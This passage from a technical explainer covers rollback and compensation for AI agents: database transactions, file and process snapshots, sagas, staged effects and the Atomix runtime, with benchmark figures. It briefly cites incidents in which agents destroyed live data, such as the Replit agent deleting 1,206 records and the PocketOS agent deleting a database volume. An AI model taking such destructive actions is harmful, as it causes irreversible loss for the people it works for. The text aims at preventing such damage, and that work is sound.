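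Many outside services lack even the simpler forms of recovery. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian* that services an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, may offer neither snapshots nor an undo operation.

### Giving an agent a database it can roll back

The simplest option is to let the agent open a transaction in SQL, the language most databases use. The agent makes its changes, queries the result, and commits or rolls back. If the Replit agent had worked this way, it could have counted the executive records after running its commands, found that 1,206 were gone, and restored them with one instruction.

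Rolling back a transaction can't undo some commands. MySQL commits automatically when someone drops a table, whereas PostgreSQL can roll that back. The PocketOS agent used the cloud host's interface to delete the volume that stored the database, which no database transaction could have reversed.

A *database branch* is a separate version of a database that shares unchanged data with the original. Neon provides branches for PostgreSQL, and Dolt is a database with Git-like branching and merging. An agent can try a repair on a branch and let someone inspect it before it is applied to the live data. But customers keep using the live version in the meantime, so the two versions diverge and someone has to reconcile them.

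Guo and colleagues built Planarian to undo changes even after a database has committed them. A program between the agent and the database turns each change into three statements, which save the old values of the affected rows, make the agent's change, and record which rows changed. All three run in a single transaction, so the database can't make the change without also saving what it needs to reverse it. If Planarian can't make a request reversible, it rejects the request before running it.

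Planarian added 3% to the total time in a replay of 50 recorded database tasks, with a snapshot after every request and a rollback of both the database and the agent's sandbox. That overhead is small, but Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. In a live booking system, restoring an old row could erase a change that a customer made after the agent edited it.

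### Snapshots of files and processes

Changes to files are easier to make all-or-nothing, because an agent often has a workspace to itself. A *Git worktree* gives it a working copy of a project in its own folder, and the developer can merge the changes or delete the copy. But the agent's commands can still install packages or change files elsewhere on the machine.

*Copy-on-write* file systems cover more. They take a snapshot by preserving the existing data and writing later changes elsewhere, so a snapshot of a huge directory takes up almost no extra space at first. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses this approach in BranchFS, which lets an agent try several fixes in parallel, each in its own branch. BranchFS copies a file into the branch when the agent first edits it, and leaves a marker to hide the original if the agent deletes it. Committing a branch applies its edits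 and deletions to the parent workspace and invalidates the competing branches, since they started from files that are now out of date.

Creating a branch in BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the workspace held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes took 0.3 milliseconds, and committing 1 MB took 2.1. Files were read at 19% of normal speed in the ordinary mode and 82% in a faster one. Wang and Zheng also propose an operating-system call, `branch()`, that would manage the programs running in each branch, but had not built it. BranchFS doesn't roll back network effects.

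If a BranchFS branch contains a link to an absolute path outside it, the link leads to the real files, so a clean-up can reach them. The agent that deleted 48,218 live files in September 2026 was cleaning a test copy with much the same defect, though on Windows and without BranchFS. A developer who relies on a disposable copy should first check where its links go.

For tasks that also depend on running programs, *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves files and program memory together. The researchers found that each step of a coding agent's search changed on average about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the file system, so copying everything at each checkpoint was mostly wasteful. DeltaBox instead freezes the current layer of files and starts a new one on top. It also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process that it can quickly duplicate.

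DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, entirely while the agent waits for the model's next response. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has already discarded the frozen process and has to load it from disk. On the same kind of task, E2B, a widely used sandbox system, took more than a second to save and 425 milliseconds to restore.

Crab, built by Wu and colleagues, saves time by skipping unnecessary checkpoints. It tracks what each turn changes in the operating system and saves files, processes, both or nothing. It missed no changes in a test on 2,063 turns that the researchers had labeled by hand, but it sometimes saved files that had not really changed.

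In crash tests, Crab recovered every task, and its running time stayed within 1.9% of that of a run without crashes or checkpoints, even with 96 sandboxes on one machine. With that many sandboxes, saving everything after every turn made one agent's tasks take 3.78 times as long.

| Tool | What it restores | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Project files | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s |
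| BranchFS | Workspace files | 0.3 ms | 0.3–0.9 ms |
| E2B | Files and processes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Files and processes | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Crab | Files and processes | 100 ms (median) | 1 s (99th percentile) |

The times come from different machines and workloads, so small differences mean little. The BranchFS figures are for creating and discarding a branch. Most of these tools can save a checkpoint in a small fraction of the seconds a model takes to choose its next action, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave an agent without rollback when it works inside a sandbox.

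Wu and colleagues also estimated how much self-repair a rollback could replace. In one successful run, an agent trying to start a virtual machine spent 17 of its 52 steps undoing earlier mistakes. For about three minutes, it struggled with a process it couldn't kill, which was blocking a port it needed. Replacing each of these repairs with a one-second rollback would shorten the run from 434 seconds to 307, or by 29%. Another run, in which an agent sorted documents, would be only 3% shorter.

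These savings are calculated from recordings and assume that the agent would roll back at the right moments, to the right checkpoints, and then carry on exactly as before. A live agent might do worse, or avoid some later mistakes by starting from a clean state.

### The four properties, rewritten for agents

These tools restore the state an agent was working in, but they can't check whether its work is any good. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) try to do both by redefining the four ACID properties.

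| Property | Version for agents |
|---|---|
| Atomicity | Effects become visible only if every required action and check succeeds. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates the recoverable ones. |
| Consistency | The steps may vary from run to run, but the result must meet the task's conditions and fit the evidence. |
| Isolation | Agents working at the same time must not invalidate each other's results, though they may share information. |
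| Durability | Results, evidence and recovery information survive outside the model's context. |

This atomicity is much weaker than a database's because it covers only what is "recoverable". If an agent sends an email and then fails, the system can meet the definition by compensating for what is recoverable, even though the email is still in the recipient's inbox. Consistency is more ambitious than in a database, because it requires an answer to be well supported rather than to satisfy fixed rules.

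Sun and colleagues tested the idea with ACID-Agent, which analyses data. In each cycle, it explores the data with read-only code, writes and runs its analysis, then checks the result. If the check fails, ACID-Agent discards the attempt's files and conversation and tries again, up to twice.

The check looks for errors, asks a language model to review the work, and measures whether the code depends on what the agent found in the data. For that measurement, a small model calculates its confidence in a piece of code y given a context x:

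c(y | x) = exp[(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens, or short pieces of text, that make up the code, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each one. The formula gives the geometric mean of these probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 0.8, the confidence is 0.8. ACID-Agent calculates the confidence with and without the evidence from its exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent retries. The method can't catch a mistake in the evidence, because code based on a misread table would pass.

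Sun and colleagues compared ACID-Agent with Claude Code on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, using the same underlying models for both.

| Model | Claude Code score | ACID-Agent score | Claude Code cost | ACID-Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0% | 74.6% | $0.08 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.12 | $0.61 |

The gain with Qwen is large for two extra cents. With GLM, the stronger model, the cost rises fivefold for 3.2 points.

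Discarding failed attempts seems to account for part of ACID-Agent's gain. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, ACID-Agent with Qwen scored 90.0%. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts leave their files and messages behind, the score fell to 78.3%. Running Claude Code three times and taking the majority answer gave 75.2% and used more than twice as many tokens as ACID-Agent, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. But ACID-Agent's lead over Claude Code with Qwen was largest on the environmental tasks, so the effect may be smaller on other tasks.

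The experiments are good evidence for checking work before building on it and for clearing away failed attempts. They are weak evidence about transactions, because Sun and colleagues did not test the problems ACID was designed to solve. They did not crash the system partway through a commit, give it outside effects to reverse, or have several agents write to the same data.

### Where the guarantee stops

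Suppose the agent keeps its own database of bookings and opens a transaction in it before booking the trip. It books the flight and saves the airline's reference number, does the same for the hotel, and then fails to get a car. Rolling back returns the database to its earlier state, but the airline still has the traveller's $400. The rollback may also erase the reference number the agent needs to cancel the flight. The agent should keep a record of outside actions somewhere the rollback doesn't affect.

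Larger checkpoints also cannot undo an agent's effects on outside systems. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for checkpointing agents. Some save only the conversation and task progress, others add project files, and a few save the whole machine. None of them restores a remote mailbox or a payment system, and an agent that resumes from an old checkpoint can make new errors because those outside systems have changed since it was saved.

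Time also limits when an agent's actions can be made all-or-nothing. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) contrasts database transactions, which finish in microseconds, with model responses, which take seconds to minutes. If each transaction locks a record for 100 microseconds, 10,000 of them can update it in a second. If an agent locks the record for a single turn, everyone else who needs it has to wait until the turn ends. The median turn in Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench recordings lasted 3.34 seconds, and most repairs take several turns.

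The main alternative is to work without locks and check for conflicts just before committing. If there is a conflict, the agent must discard work that may have taken minutes of expensive computation. *Atomix* (2026) points out that locking only during each tool call doesn't solve the problem either, because another agent can change the data after the first agent has read it and is still planning. For example, two agents could see the same last free hotel room and each plan a trip around it.

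A sensible compromise is to let the agent plan before it opens a transaction. The agent then opens a short transaction that checks whether the facts behind the plan still hold and makes the changes only if they do. If a room it planned to book is no longer available, for example, the transaction aborts and the agent plans again. Others don't have to wait while the agent plans, though the agent may have to repeat some of its work.

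All-or-nothing execution doesn't help when the plan itself is wrong. Suppose a traveller needs to arrive on the 14th and the agent books everything for the 13th. Even if the airline, the hotel and the rental company shared one database, it would commit all three wrong bookings together and preserve them through a crash. A rule about dates would catch the error only if someone had entered the correct arrival date in the database.

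## How do sagas and compensating actions work?

A saga commits each step separately and runs compensating actions if a later step fails. This suits tasks like the trip, where no single database covers every booking and no hotel will lock a room while a model runs. A saga offers weaker guarantees than a transaction, because a failed saga can leave fees and extra records behind, and other people can act on its intermediate results before it cancels them.

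### Splitting a long transaction

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) aims to keep long database transactions from delaying other transactions. Some transactions took hours or days because they processed every account at a bank or waited for a customer to enter something, and they usually kept their data locked throughout. Long transactions were also more likely to run into a crash or a deadlock, in which transactions wait for data locked by one another. *SAGAS* cites an analysis in which deadlock frequency rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so transactions that touch twice as many records deadlock 16 times as often.

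No locking scheme could solve this in general, but some tasks don't need to keep all their data locked. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a customer reserves seats on several flights, pausing after each one. Once the customer has a seat on the first flight, other people can safely book seats on the same plane. But the customer wants all of the seats or none, so the system can't treat the reservations as unrelated.

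Their solution is to divide the task into transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and to write a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each Tᵢ except the last. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step succeeds,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the saga stops after j steps, where 0 ≤ j < n, and compensates for them in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once it commits.

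Compensating for the finished steps is called *backward recovery*. Suppose T₁ and T₂ have committed and the saga fails halfway through T₃. The database first uses its log to undo T₃, as it would for any transaction. It then runs C₂ and C₁ as new transactions and logs each one, so that it can finish the remaining work after another crash.

*Forward recovery* resumes the saga and finishes it. This requires a save-point, a saved copy of the program's state between two transactions. If the last save-point came after T₂ and the system crashes during T₄, the system undoes T₄, compensates for T₃, and then runs both again. In a saga that books hotels, that could mean paying a fee to cancel a room and then booking the same room again. Taking a save-point after every step avoids this. If the saga also never needs to abort, it needs no compensations.

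Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest pure forward recovery for jobs like adding interest to every account at a bank. It works only if each step will eventually succeed with enough retries, which is not true of booking a rental car.

### The trip as a saga

The trip has four steps: book the flight (T₁), the hotel (T₂) and the car (T₃), then send the confirmation email (T₄). The car booking fails, so the saga cancels the hotel (C₂) and then the flight (C₁). The full sequence is T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁.

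| Step | Result | Traveller's total cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: book flight | Commits | $400 |
| T₂: book hotel | Commits | $700 |
| T₃: book car | Fails | $700 |
| C₂: cancel hotel | $250 refunded | $450 |
| C₁: cancel flight | $400 refunded | $50 |

The saga guaranteed only that the compensations would run, and they did. The hotel's compensation includes a fee, so the traveller has lost $50 and has no trip.

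Running compensating actions in reverse order matters when one step builds on another. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey by Colombo and Pace, gives the example of an online bookshop that lowers its stock count, then packs the books and charges the customer. If the courier booking then fails, the shop should unpack the books before it raises the stock count again. Otherwise, if the unpacking fails, the shop's records will list books as available while they are still sealed in a box.

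The flight and the hotel don't depend on each other in this way, so the traveller loses $50 whichever one the agent cancels first. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* notes that compensations need not run in the reverse of the original order and can sometimes run in parallel. If the hotel's fee rises from $50 to the full $300 at 6 p.m., the agent should therefore cancel the hotel first, regardless of when it was booked.

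Suppose the agent sent the confirmation email before it tried to book the car. The compensating action is a second email correcting the first, which Garcia-Molina and Salem also suggest for letters. If the agent ran its compensating actions in strict reverse order, it would send the correction before cancelling any bookings, and would announce cancellations that might still fail. It makes more sense to cancel the bookings first and then report what the traveller got back.

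Even then, the residue may have grown, because the traveller could have relied on the first email and bought an $80 concert ticket for that evening. The saga has no compensation for the ticket because it has no record of the purchase.

A failed step doesn't always justify cancelling the others. Microsoft describes a customer who has booked flights from Seattle to London and Paris but can't get a room at the chosen London hotel. It recommends offering another London hotel and letting the customer decide whether to cancel.

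### Why a compensation is not an inverse

A compensation undoes what a step did, such as booking a seat, but does not necessarily return the database to its earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem use a seat count to make this point. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, an agent's booking makes 101, and two other people then book seats, bringing the count to 103. If the agent's compensation restored the old count of 100, the count would omit the two other passengers. The compensation has to subtract one from the current count instead, which leaves 102.

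A compensation also leaves the original action on record. This can help when an agent made the mistake, because someone can check what it did.

Compensating actions can reverse some actions more fully than others. A bank can stop payment on a printed cheque if nobody has cashed it, but Garcia-Molina and Salem also mention a transaction that fires a missile, which may be impossible to undo.

### When compensation leaves other people's work intact

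In 1990, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz set out conditions under which a compensation leaves other transactions unaffected. They began with the basic requirement that if a compensation runs immediately after its transaction, the database must end up as it started, as Even and Spelt's *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing* explains.

The case is harder when other transactions run between T and its compensation and use data that T may have changed. In Colombo and Pace's summary, the compensation is sound if those transactions turn out exactly as they would have if T had never run.

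Call the transactions in between D. One way to satisfy the condition is for T and D to *commute*, which means that they give the same results in either order. Then

T, D, C = D, T, C = D

The first step swaps T and D, which is allowed because they commute. That puts C immediately after T, so T and C cancel, leaving only D. *Limits of Commutativity on Abstract Data Types* (2010) proves the same result for any number of operations that all commute with one another, when the system undoes some of them.

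Suppose a bank account holds $20 and an agent deposits $100 in it by mistake. Before the agent notices, the account holder deposits another $50, bringing the balance to $170. The agent then takes its $100 back, leaving $70, which is what the account would have held without the mistake. Deposits commute, meaning their order doesn't change the final balance, so the agent can reverse its deposit without affecting the account holder's.

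If the account holder instead withdraws $80, the balance falls from $120 to $40. Taking back the $100 would now leave −$60. The deposit and the withdrawal don't commute, because without the mistaken deposit the bank would have refused the withdrawal. If the bank forbids overdrafts, it will reject the compensation, and retrying won't help until someone pays more money in. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001) use a similar example in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* to argue that a deposit in an independent bank's database can't safely count as compensatable.

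The flight booking can fail the condition too. It commutes with everyone else's bookings when the plane has plenty of seats, but if the agent takes the last seat, the airline may turn away another traveller, and cancelling an hour later doesn't bring that traveller back.

Most real compensations don't meet even the basic requirement. Cancelling the hotel one second after booking it still costs $50, so the traveller isn't back where they started. Colombo and Pace acknowledge that perfect compensation is rare, and describe a looser approach in which the final state only has to be equivalent to the original by some chosen standard. For example, a travel company could decide that having no bookings and being up to $50 poorer is close enough to never having booked. That standard is workable for software, but the traveller who pays the $50 should have some say in it.

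### The point of no return

Some steps have no acceptable compensation. Zhang and colleagues sort the steps of a transaction that spans several databases into three types:

- A *compensatable* step can be undone in effect after it commits, like the hotel booking.
- A *retriable* step is sure to succeed if the system tries it enough times. Depositing money is retriable because accounts usually have no upper limit. A withdrawal isn't, because the account may not hold enough.
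- A *pivot* is neither. Their example is a non-refundable plane ticket, which the customer can't return and which may never be available.

A saga's compensatable steps must commit first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps, to ensure that the saga can finish. If anything fails before the pivot commits, compensating actions can undo the steps that have already committed. Once the pivot has committed, the saga has to continue to the end, which it can do because only retriable steps remain. A saga can't safely have a second pivot, because if that pivot failed after the first had committed, the saga could not be undone and might not be able to finish.

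Suppose the traveller's $400 ticket is non-refundable. In the original order, the agent buys it first, so when the car booking fails, the traveller is left with a ticket they can't return. A better order is hotel, car, flight, email. If the car isn't available, the agent hasn't bought the ticket yet and only has to cancel the hotel, for $50. The confirmation email goes last because the agent can keep trying to send it. arc42, a software-architecture resource, lists sending an email before the pivot as a common sequencing error.

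Reordering the bookings helps even when the flight is refundable, as in the original example. The hotel is the only booking known to carry a cancellation fee, so the agent should book the flight, then the car, then the hotel. If the car booking fails, the agent cancels the flight for a full refund. The same failure cost the traveller $50 in the original example because the agent had already booked the hotel. The drawback is that the hotel may fill up while the agent looks for a car.

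A retriable step must be able to succeed eventually. If the traveller's address is wrong, the email will never arrive however often the agent sends it, so the agent should check the address before the pivot. Retrying must also be harmless. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* requires the steps after the pivot to be idempotent. Otherwise, a temporary fault could lead to five confirmation emails.

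Zhang and colleagues also let a transaction include alternatives in order of preference. In their travel example, the customer gets a rental car from Avis or, if that fails, a seat in a limousine to and from the hotel. Alternatives make a saga less likely to need its compensations, but somebody has to decide beforehand that the customer would accept a limousine.

### What other people see in the meantime

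Each step of a saga commits before the saga ends, so other people and programs can see its results and act on them. Microsoft describes three problems this causes.

The first is a *dirty read*, in which someone relies on a change that the saga later reverses. A colleague's agent might see the hotel on the traveller's itinerary and book a dinner nearby. If the car booking then fails, the saga cancels the hotel but not the dinner, which it has no record of.

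In a *lost update*, one change overwrites another. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (Richardson, 2019) describes a customer who cancels an order while a saga is still creating it. The cancellation sets the order's status to "cancelled", but the saga then overwrites that with "approved", and the customer unexpectedly receives the order.

A *non-repeatable read* happens when data changes between two steps that both use it. The agent might see a room for $300 while planning the trip, then find that it costs $340 when booking.

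Suppose a saga withdraws $200 from one account in its first step and deposits it in another in its third. If the $200 is recorded only in the program's memory between those steps, an auditor who adds up every account will find $200 missing. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend recording the money in the database as funds in transit, although the auditor's software must then include those funds in its total.

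Richardson solves the lost update by giving each new order the status "pending" until the saga finishes. If the customer tries to cancel a pending order, the service returns an error with a message to try again later. This status is called a *semantic lock* because other programs are written to treat it as a lock, though the database doesn't enforce it. Microsoft lists it with five other countermeasures, several of which Richardson (2017) had also presented in conference slides.

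| Countermeasure | How it works | How the trip could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic lock | Mark a record as pending until the saga ends | Show the hotel as pending, so that nobody plans a dinner around it |
| Reread values | Check that data hasn't changed before acting on it | Confirm that the room still costs $300 just before booking |
| Commutative updates | Make changes that give the same result in any order | Subtract $300 from the travel budget instead of writing a new total |
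| Pessimistic view | Reorder the steps so that others don't rely on changes the saga may reverse | Reduce the budget at once, but add refunds back only when they are final |
| Version file | Record every operation and apply them in the right order | If a cancellation arrives before its booking, make sure the booking stays cancelled |
| Choice by value | Use stricter methods where more is at stake | Use a saga for a $300 room and a full transaction for a large payment |

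Semantic locks protect a record only from programs that check its status, and an agent with direct access to the database can ignore that status. Richardson's claim that these locks can make sagas "ACID again" therefore seems too strong. The locks also bring back some of the waiting that sagas were meant to avoid. If a saga stalls, its records can stay pending indefinitely, so arc42 recommends a time limit on each step and an alert when the oldest unfinished saga reaches a certain age.

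An agent can use only some of these methods on other companies' systems. It can reread the hotel's price before booking and mark its own itinerary as pending, but it can't make the hotel treat a booking as provisional unless the hotel offers that service. Rereading also leaves a short gap in which the price can change again, unless the hotel lets the agent attach a condition to the booking, such as a maximum price.

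### What a compensation needs

A compensation that seems correct when designed can still fail if the agent lacks the information to run it. For example, to cancel a hotel booking, the agent needs the booking reference, which doesn't exist until the hotel returns it. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore have each step register its compensation, with any inputs it will need, when the step commits.

The record should also show whether the step changed anything. Even and Spelt studied a database for editing linked documents, where one operation adds a link to a set. If the link is already there, adding it has no effect, but an undo that doesn't check for this would still remove it. Their version of the operation returns "true" only if it added the link, and the undo checks that result before removing anything. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that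 undo operations like this one reverse the originals.

Agents can easily make the same mistake. Suppose an agent gives Alice access to a shared folder that she could already open. If it later compensates by removing her access, she is worse off than if it had done nothing.

A compensation also needs permission to run. An access token that lets the agent book rooms may not let it cancel them, or may expire before a long saga fails. The developer should check the token's permissions and expiry before the agent books anything. But broad permission to cancel and delete is dangerous, as the PocketOS deletion showed, so it is best to let each compensation act only on things the same saga created.

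A compensation must also be idempotent, because a crash can happen after it takes effect but before the system records it. A refund, for example, needs an idempotency key so that a retry doesn't issue it twice.

Repeatable steps don't solve every timing problem. According to arc42, a charge that seemed to time out can go through after the saga has refunded it. If the payment company had no record of the charge when the refund request arrived, it may have rejected the request as an error, and the traveller then pays for nothing. The company can prevent this by recording the refund request and cancelling the late charge, which is the version-file method from the table.

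Finally, somebody has to decide what happens if a compensation fails. Zhang and colleagues assume that a compensation will succeed if the system keeps retrying it. That is reasonable when the hotel's server is briefly down, but not when the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed or the code has a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem recognise that a saga with a faulty compensation can neither finish nor abort. They suggest writing a second version of the compensation that reaches the same result by a different method, or asking a programmer to fix the fault. The saga holds no database locks in the meantime, so a slow repair doesn't block other transactions, but the traveller can still lose money if the hotel's refund deadline passes first.

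For an agent, the sensible fallback is usually to stop and alert a person. The alert should list the bookings the agent has cancelled, those still active, and what each remaining cancellation would cost.

### Cloudflare's workflow rollbacks

In 2026, Cloudflare added sagas to Workflows, its service for running multi-step programs that can survive a crash. Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, explain the design using a transfer between two banks. The program debits an account at Bank A, credits an account at Bank B, and emails both owners. The developer can attach an undo function to each step. Cloudflare calls these functions rollbacks, but they are compensating actions, because Bank A has already committed the debit.

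Workflows saves a record of which steps started, which finished and what they returned. If the program fails, Workflows runs the undo functions one at a time, beginning with the most recently started step. It uses start order because parallel steps can finish in any order. If the program catches an error and continues, for example by trying another rental company, Workflows doesn't undo anything at that point.

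After a crash, Workflows still has this record but may have lost its connection to the undo functions. It restores the connection by rerunning the program from the start, using the saved results of completed steps instead of repeating them. Garcia-Molina and Salem anticipated this problem. A database can undo an ordinary transaction from its log alone, but undoing a saga also requires the code for its compensations, so they proposed storing that code reliably, possibly in the database itself.

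Workflows also runs the undo function of the step that failed. This is necessary because a payment company may take the money and the step may then fail before it returns the charge number. The undo function has to cope with the missing result, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose someone uses the sample code in Kavitha and colleagues' post to transfer $200:

- Bank A refuses the debit because the account is short of money. The undo function for that step credits $200 anyway, without checking whether the debit took place, so the account holder gains $200.
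- Bank B credits the $200, but the confirmation never arrives. The undo function for that step finds no result and does nothing. Workflows then refunds the $200 at Bank A, so both accounts have the money.

The banks might have their own checks that prevent these errors, and the sample is only meant to illustrate the feature. But it shows that neither "always undo" nor "undo only if there is a result" is a safe rule. The undo function should first ask the bank whether the transfer with that idempotency key went through, and reverse it only if it did.

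Developers can set how often Workflows retries each undo function and how long it waits. If one keeps failing, Workflows records the failure and doesn't run the rest. Stopping there is the wrong choice for the trip, where the two cancellations are independent. A fault in the hotel's cancellation system would leave the $400 flight booked as well, even though the agent could cancel it for a full refund while someone calls the hotel. Stopping is safer for the bookshop, which shouldn't raise its stock count until it has unpacked the books.

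## Can an agent's effects be held back until they are checked?

Some effects can be held back, if the agent can carry on without their real results. An agent's *runtime*, the software that runs its tool calls, can hold an email until the rest of the task has succeeded and then send or discard it. A discarded email needs no correction because nobody has seen it. Bookings are harder to hold because the agent often has to make a booking to find out whether it is possible. Holding an effect also does little good unless someone or something can tell whether it should go ahead.

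### The output commit problem

Systems that recover from crashes by returning to a checkpoint had this problem long before AI agents did. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't undo a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has dispensed. If the cash machine's software returns to a point before the withdrawal, it has no record of the withdrawal and may pay out the money again.

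Preventing this is called the *output commit problem*. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it has to make sure it can recover its state at the time of sending, whatever fails later. A bank could do this by saving a record of the withdrawal to disk before the machine releases the notes. The customer waits slightly longer, and Elnozahy and colleagues list this delay and the slowdown of the system itself as the two drawbacks. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) adds that each output should go out only once.

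Saving the state isn't enough for an agent, because it may want to roll back after making a mistake. The classical rule only protects against crashes, on the assumption that the program was right to dispense the cash. Suppose an agent emails a confirmation for the 13th, saves everything to disk, and then learns that the trip starts on the 14th. The saved state contains the mistake, so restoring it wouldn't correct the date. The agent's runtime should therefore hold the email until the agent is unlikely to abandon the work behind it, which usually means until the end of the task.

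*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a hiring agent that sends an offer letter while approval is still pending. If the company then denies approval, the candidate already has the offer.

### Drafts, delays and reservations

Many ordinary tools already offer some form of staging.

| Technique | What happens first | What makes it final |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes a message without sending it | A person or program sends it |
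| Delayed sending | The mail system holds the message for a set time | The time runs out |
| Soft deletion | The system hides the data but keeps it | The system erases it later |
| Reservation | The seller holds a seat or a room | The buyer confirms |

Drafts are safer than delayed sending when nobody is watching, because a delayed message, unlike a draft, goes out even if no one has reviewed it. Soft deletion has the same weakness, since the deletion becomes permanent if no one reverses it in time, but the period is often much longer. Railway, for example, allows 48 hours to restore a deleted volume.

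Programmers stage code in a similar way. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents edit a project in parallel. Coordinating software combines their edits and runs the tests, and only then opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept the changes. Until then, nothing leaves the agents' workspace.

Reservations need the seller's cooperation. The usual protocol is *try-confirm-cancel*:

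1. The agent asks each company to reserve something, and each one returns a reference for the reservation.
2. If every reservation succeeds, the agent confirms them all.
3. If any fails, the agent cancels the others. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* specifies that the reserved items then return to the inventory.

The trip's result is the same as with two-phase commit, and the failed car booking costs the traveller nothing. But the hotel only has to keep an ordinary reservation that it can let expire, rather than lock its database for a stranger's agent.

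*Atomic Distributed Transactions*, by Pardon and Pautasso, describes a version of the protocol that works over the ordinary web without extending HTTP, the standard protocol for web requests. *The Atomic Web Browser*, by Pautasso and Babazadeh, presents a browser for almost exactly this kind of trip. The user makes reservations on several sites, and the browser confirms them all once the user has finished. Both designs assume that every site supports such reservations.

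Mraz and colleagues argue that outside services should make agents' changes either tentative by default or possible to compensate. They leave open how long a service should wait before it cancels an unconfirmed change. Agents can work for minutes or hours, so a short limit would abort legitimate tasks, while a long one would tie up things that other customers want, such as rooms.

When a company doesn't offer holds, a price quote can prevent some mistakes. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and the trip is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the agent had asked for both prices before booking, it would have seen that the total was over budget.

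### How Atomix handles the trip

Atomix is a research runtime that either runs each tool call immediately or holds it. For each tool, a developer writes a short piece of code called an *adapter*, which lists what a call reads and changes and assigns its effect to a class.

| Class | During the task | If the task commits | If the task aborts | In the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, possibly at a cost | Atomix runs it at once | It stands | Atomix compensates for it | The bookings |
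| Bufferable | Atomix stages it | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it | The itinerary file |
| Irreversible | Atomix holds the call | Atomix makes the call | Atomix discards the call | The confirmation email |

*Atomix* uses a trip much like this one as its own example. If all the bookings succeed, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent books the flight, the hotel and the car. Atomix runs these calls immediately, so the agent gets the companies' real confirmations.
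2. The agent asks to send the email. Atomix holds the call and returns a placeholder reply that the email is queued.
3. When no calls are still running, the *orchestrator*, the software that coordinates the agents, *seals* the transaction. From then on, nobody can add anything to it, and any attempt to do so aborts it. Atomix needs a complete list of what the task touched before it can tell whether the task conflicts with other work.
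4. Atomix waits for earlier tasks that touch the same resources to finish.
5. It checks that nothing the agent read has changed, and runs any further check that the developer has supplied.
6. It accepts the bookings as final and sends the email.

The waiting rule in step 4 uses a numbered timeline. Each read and effect gets a number, called an *epoch*, and a transaction T has the highest epoch among its own, written e(T). Each resource r, such as a hotel booking, has a *frontier*. The orchestrator may raise the frontier to a number e only after every transaction with an epoch below e that touches r has finished. If R(T) is the set of resources that T read or may have changed, then T can commit only when

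frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose one agent, with epoch 5, is moving the hotel booking from the 13th to the 14th. A second agent, with epoch 7, has already read the old date and queued an email about it. The second agent's transaction can't commit until the booking's frontier reaches 7, which can't happen until the first agent finishes. Atomix then finds that the booking has changed since the second agent read it, so it aborts the second agent's transaction and has it retried, and the email with the old date is never sent. Agents working on other bookings don't have to wait.

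When the car booking fails in the original example, Atomix cancels the hotel and the flight and discards the email if the agent has already queued it. The traveller still loses the $50 cancellation fee, because Atomix could test whether the hotel booking was possible only by making it. Holding back the email prevents a false confirmation, but only a reservation system at the hotel would avoid the fee.

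### Testing Atomix

The first Atomix experiment tested whether it helps agents finish tasks when tools fail. GPT-4.1 attempted 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, taken from the benchmark τ-bench. Each tool call had a 10% or 30% chance of an injected fault, such as a timeout or a lost acknowledgment. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent solved it without leaving duplicates or other residue.

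| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% |
| Saga | 37% | 7% |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 33% | 3% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% |

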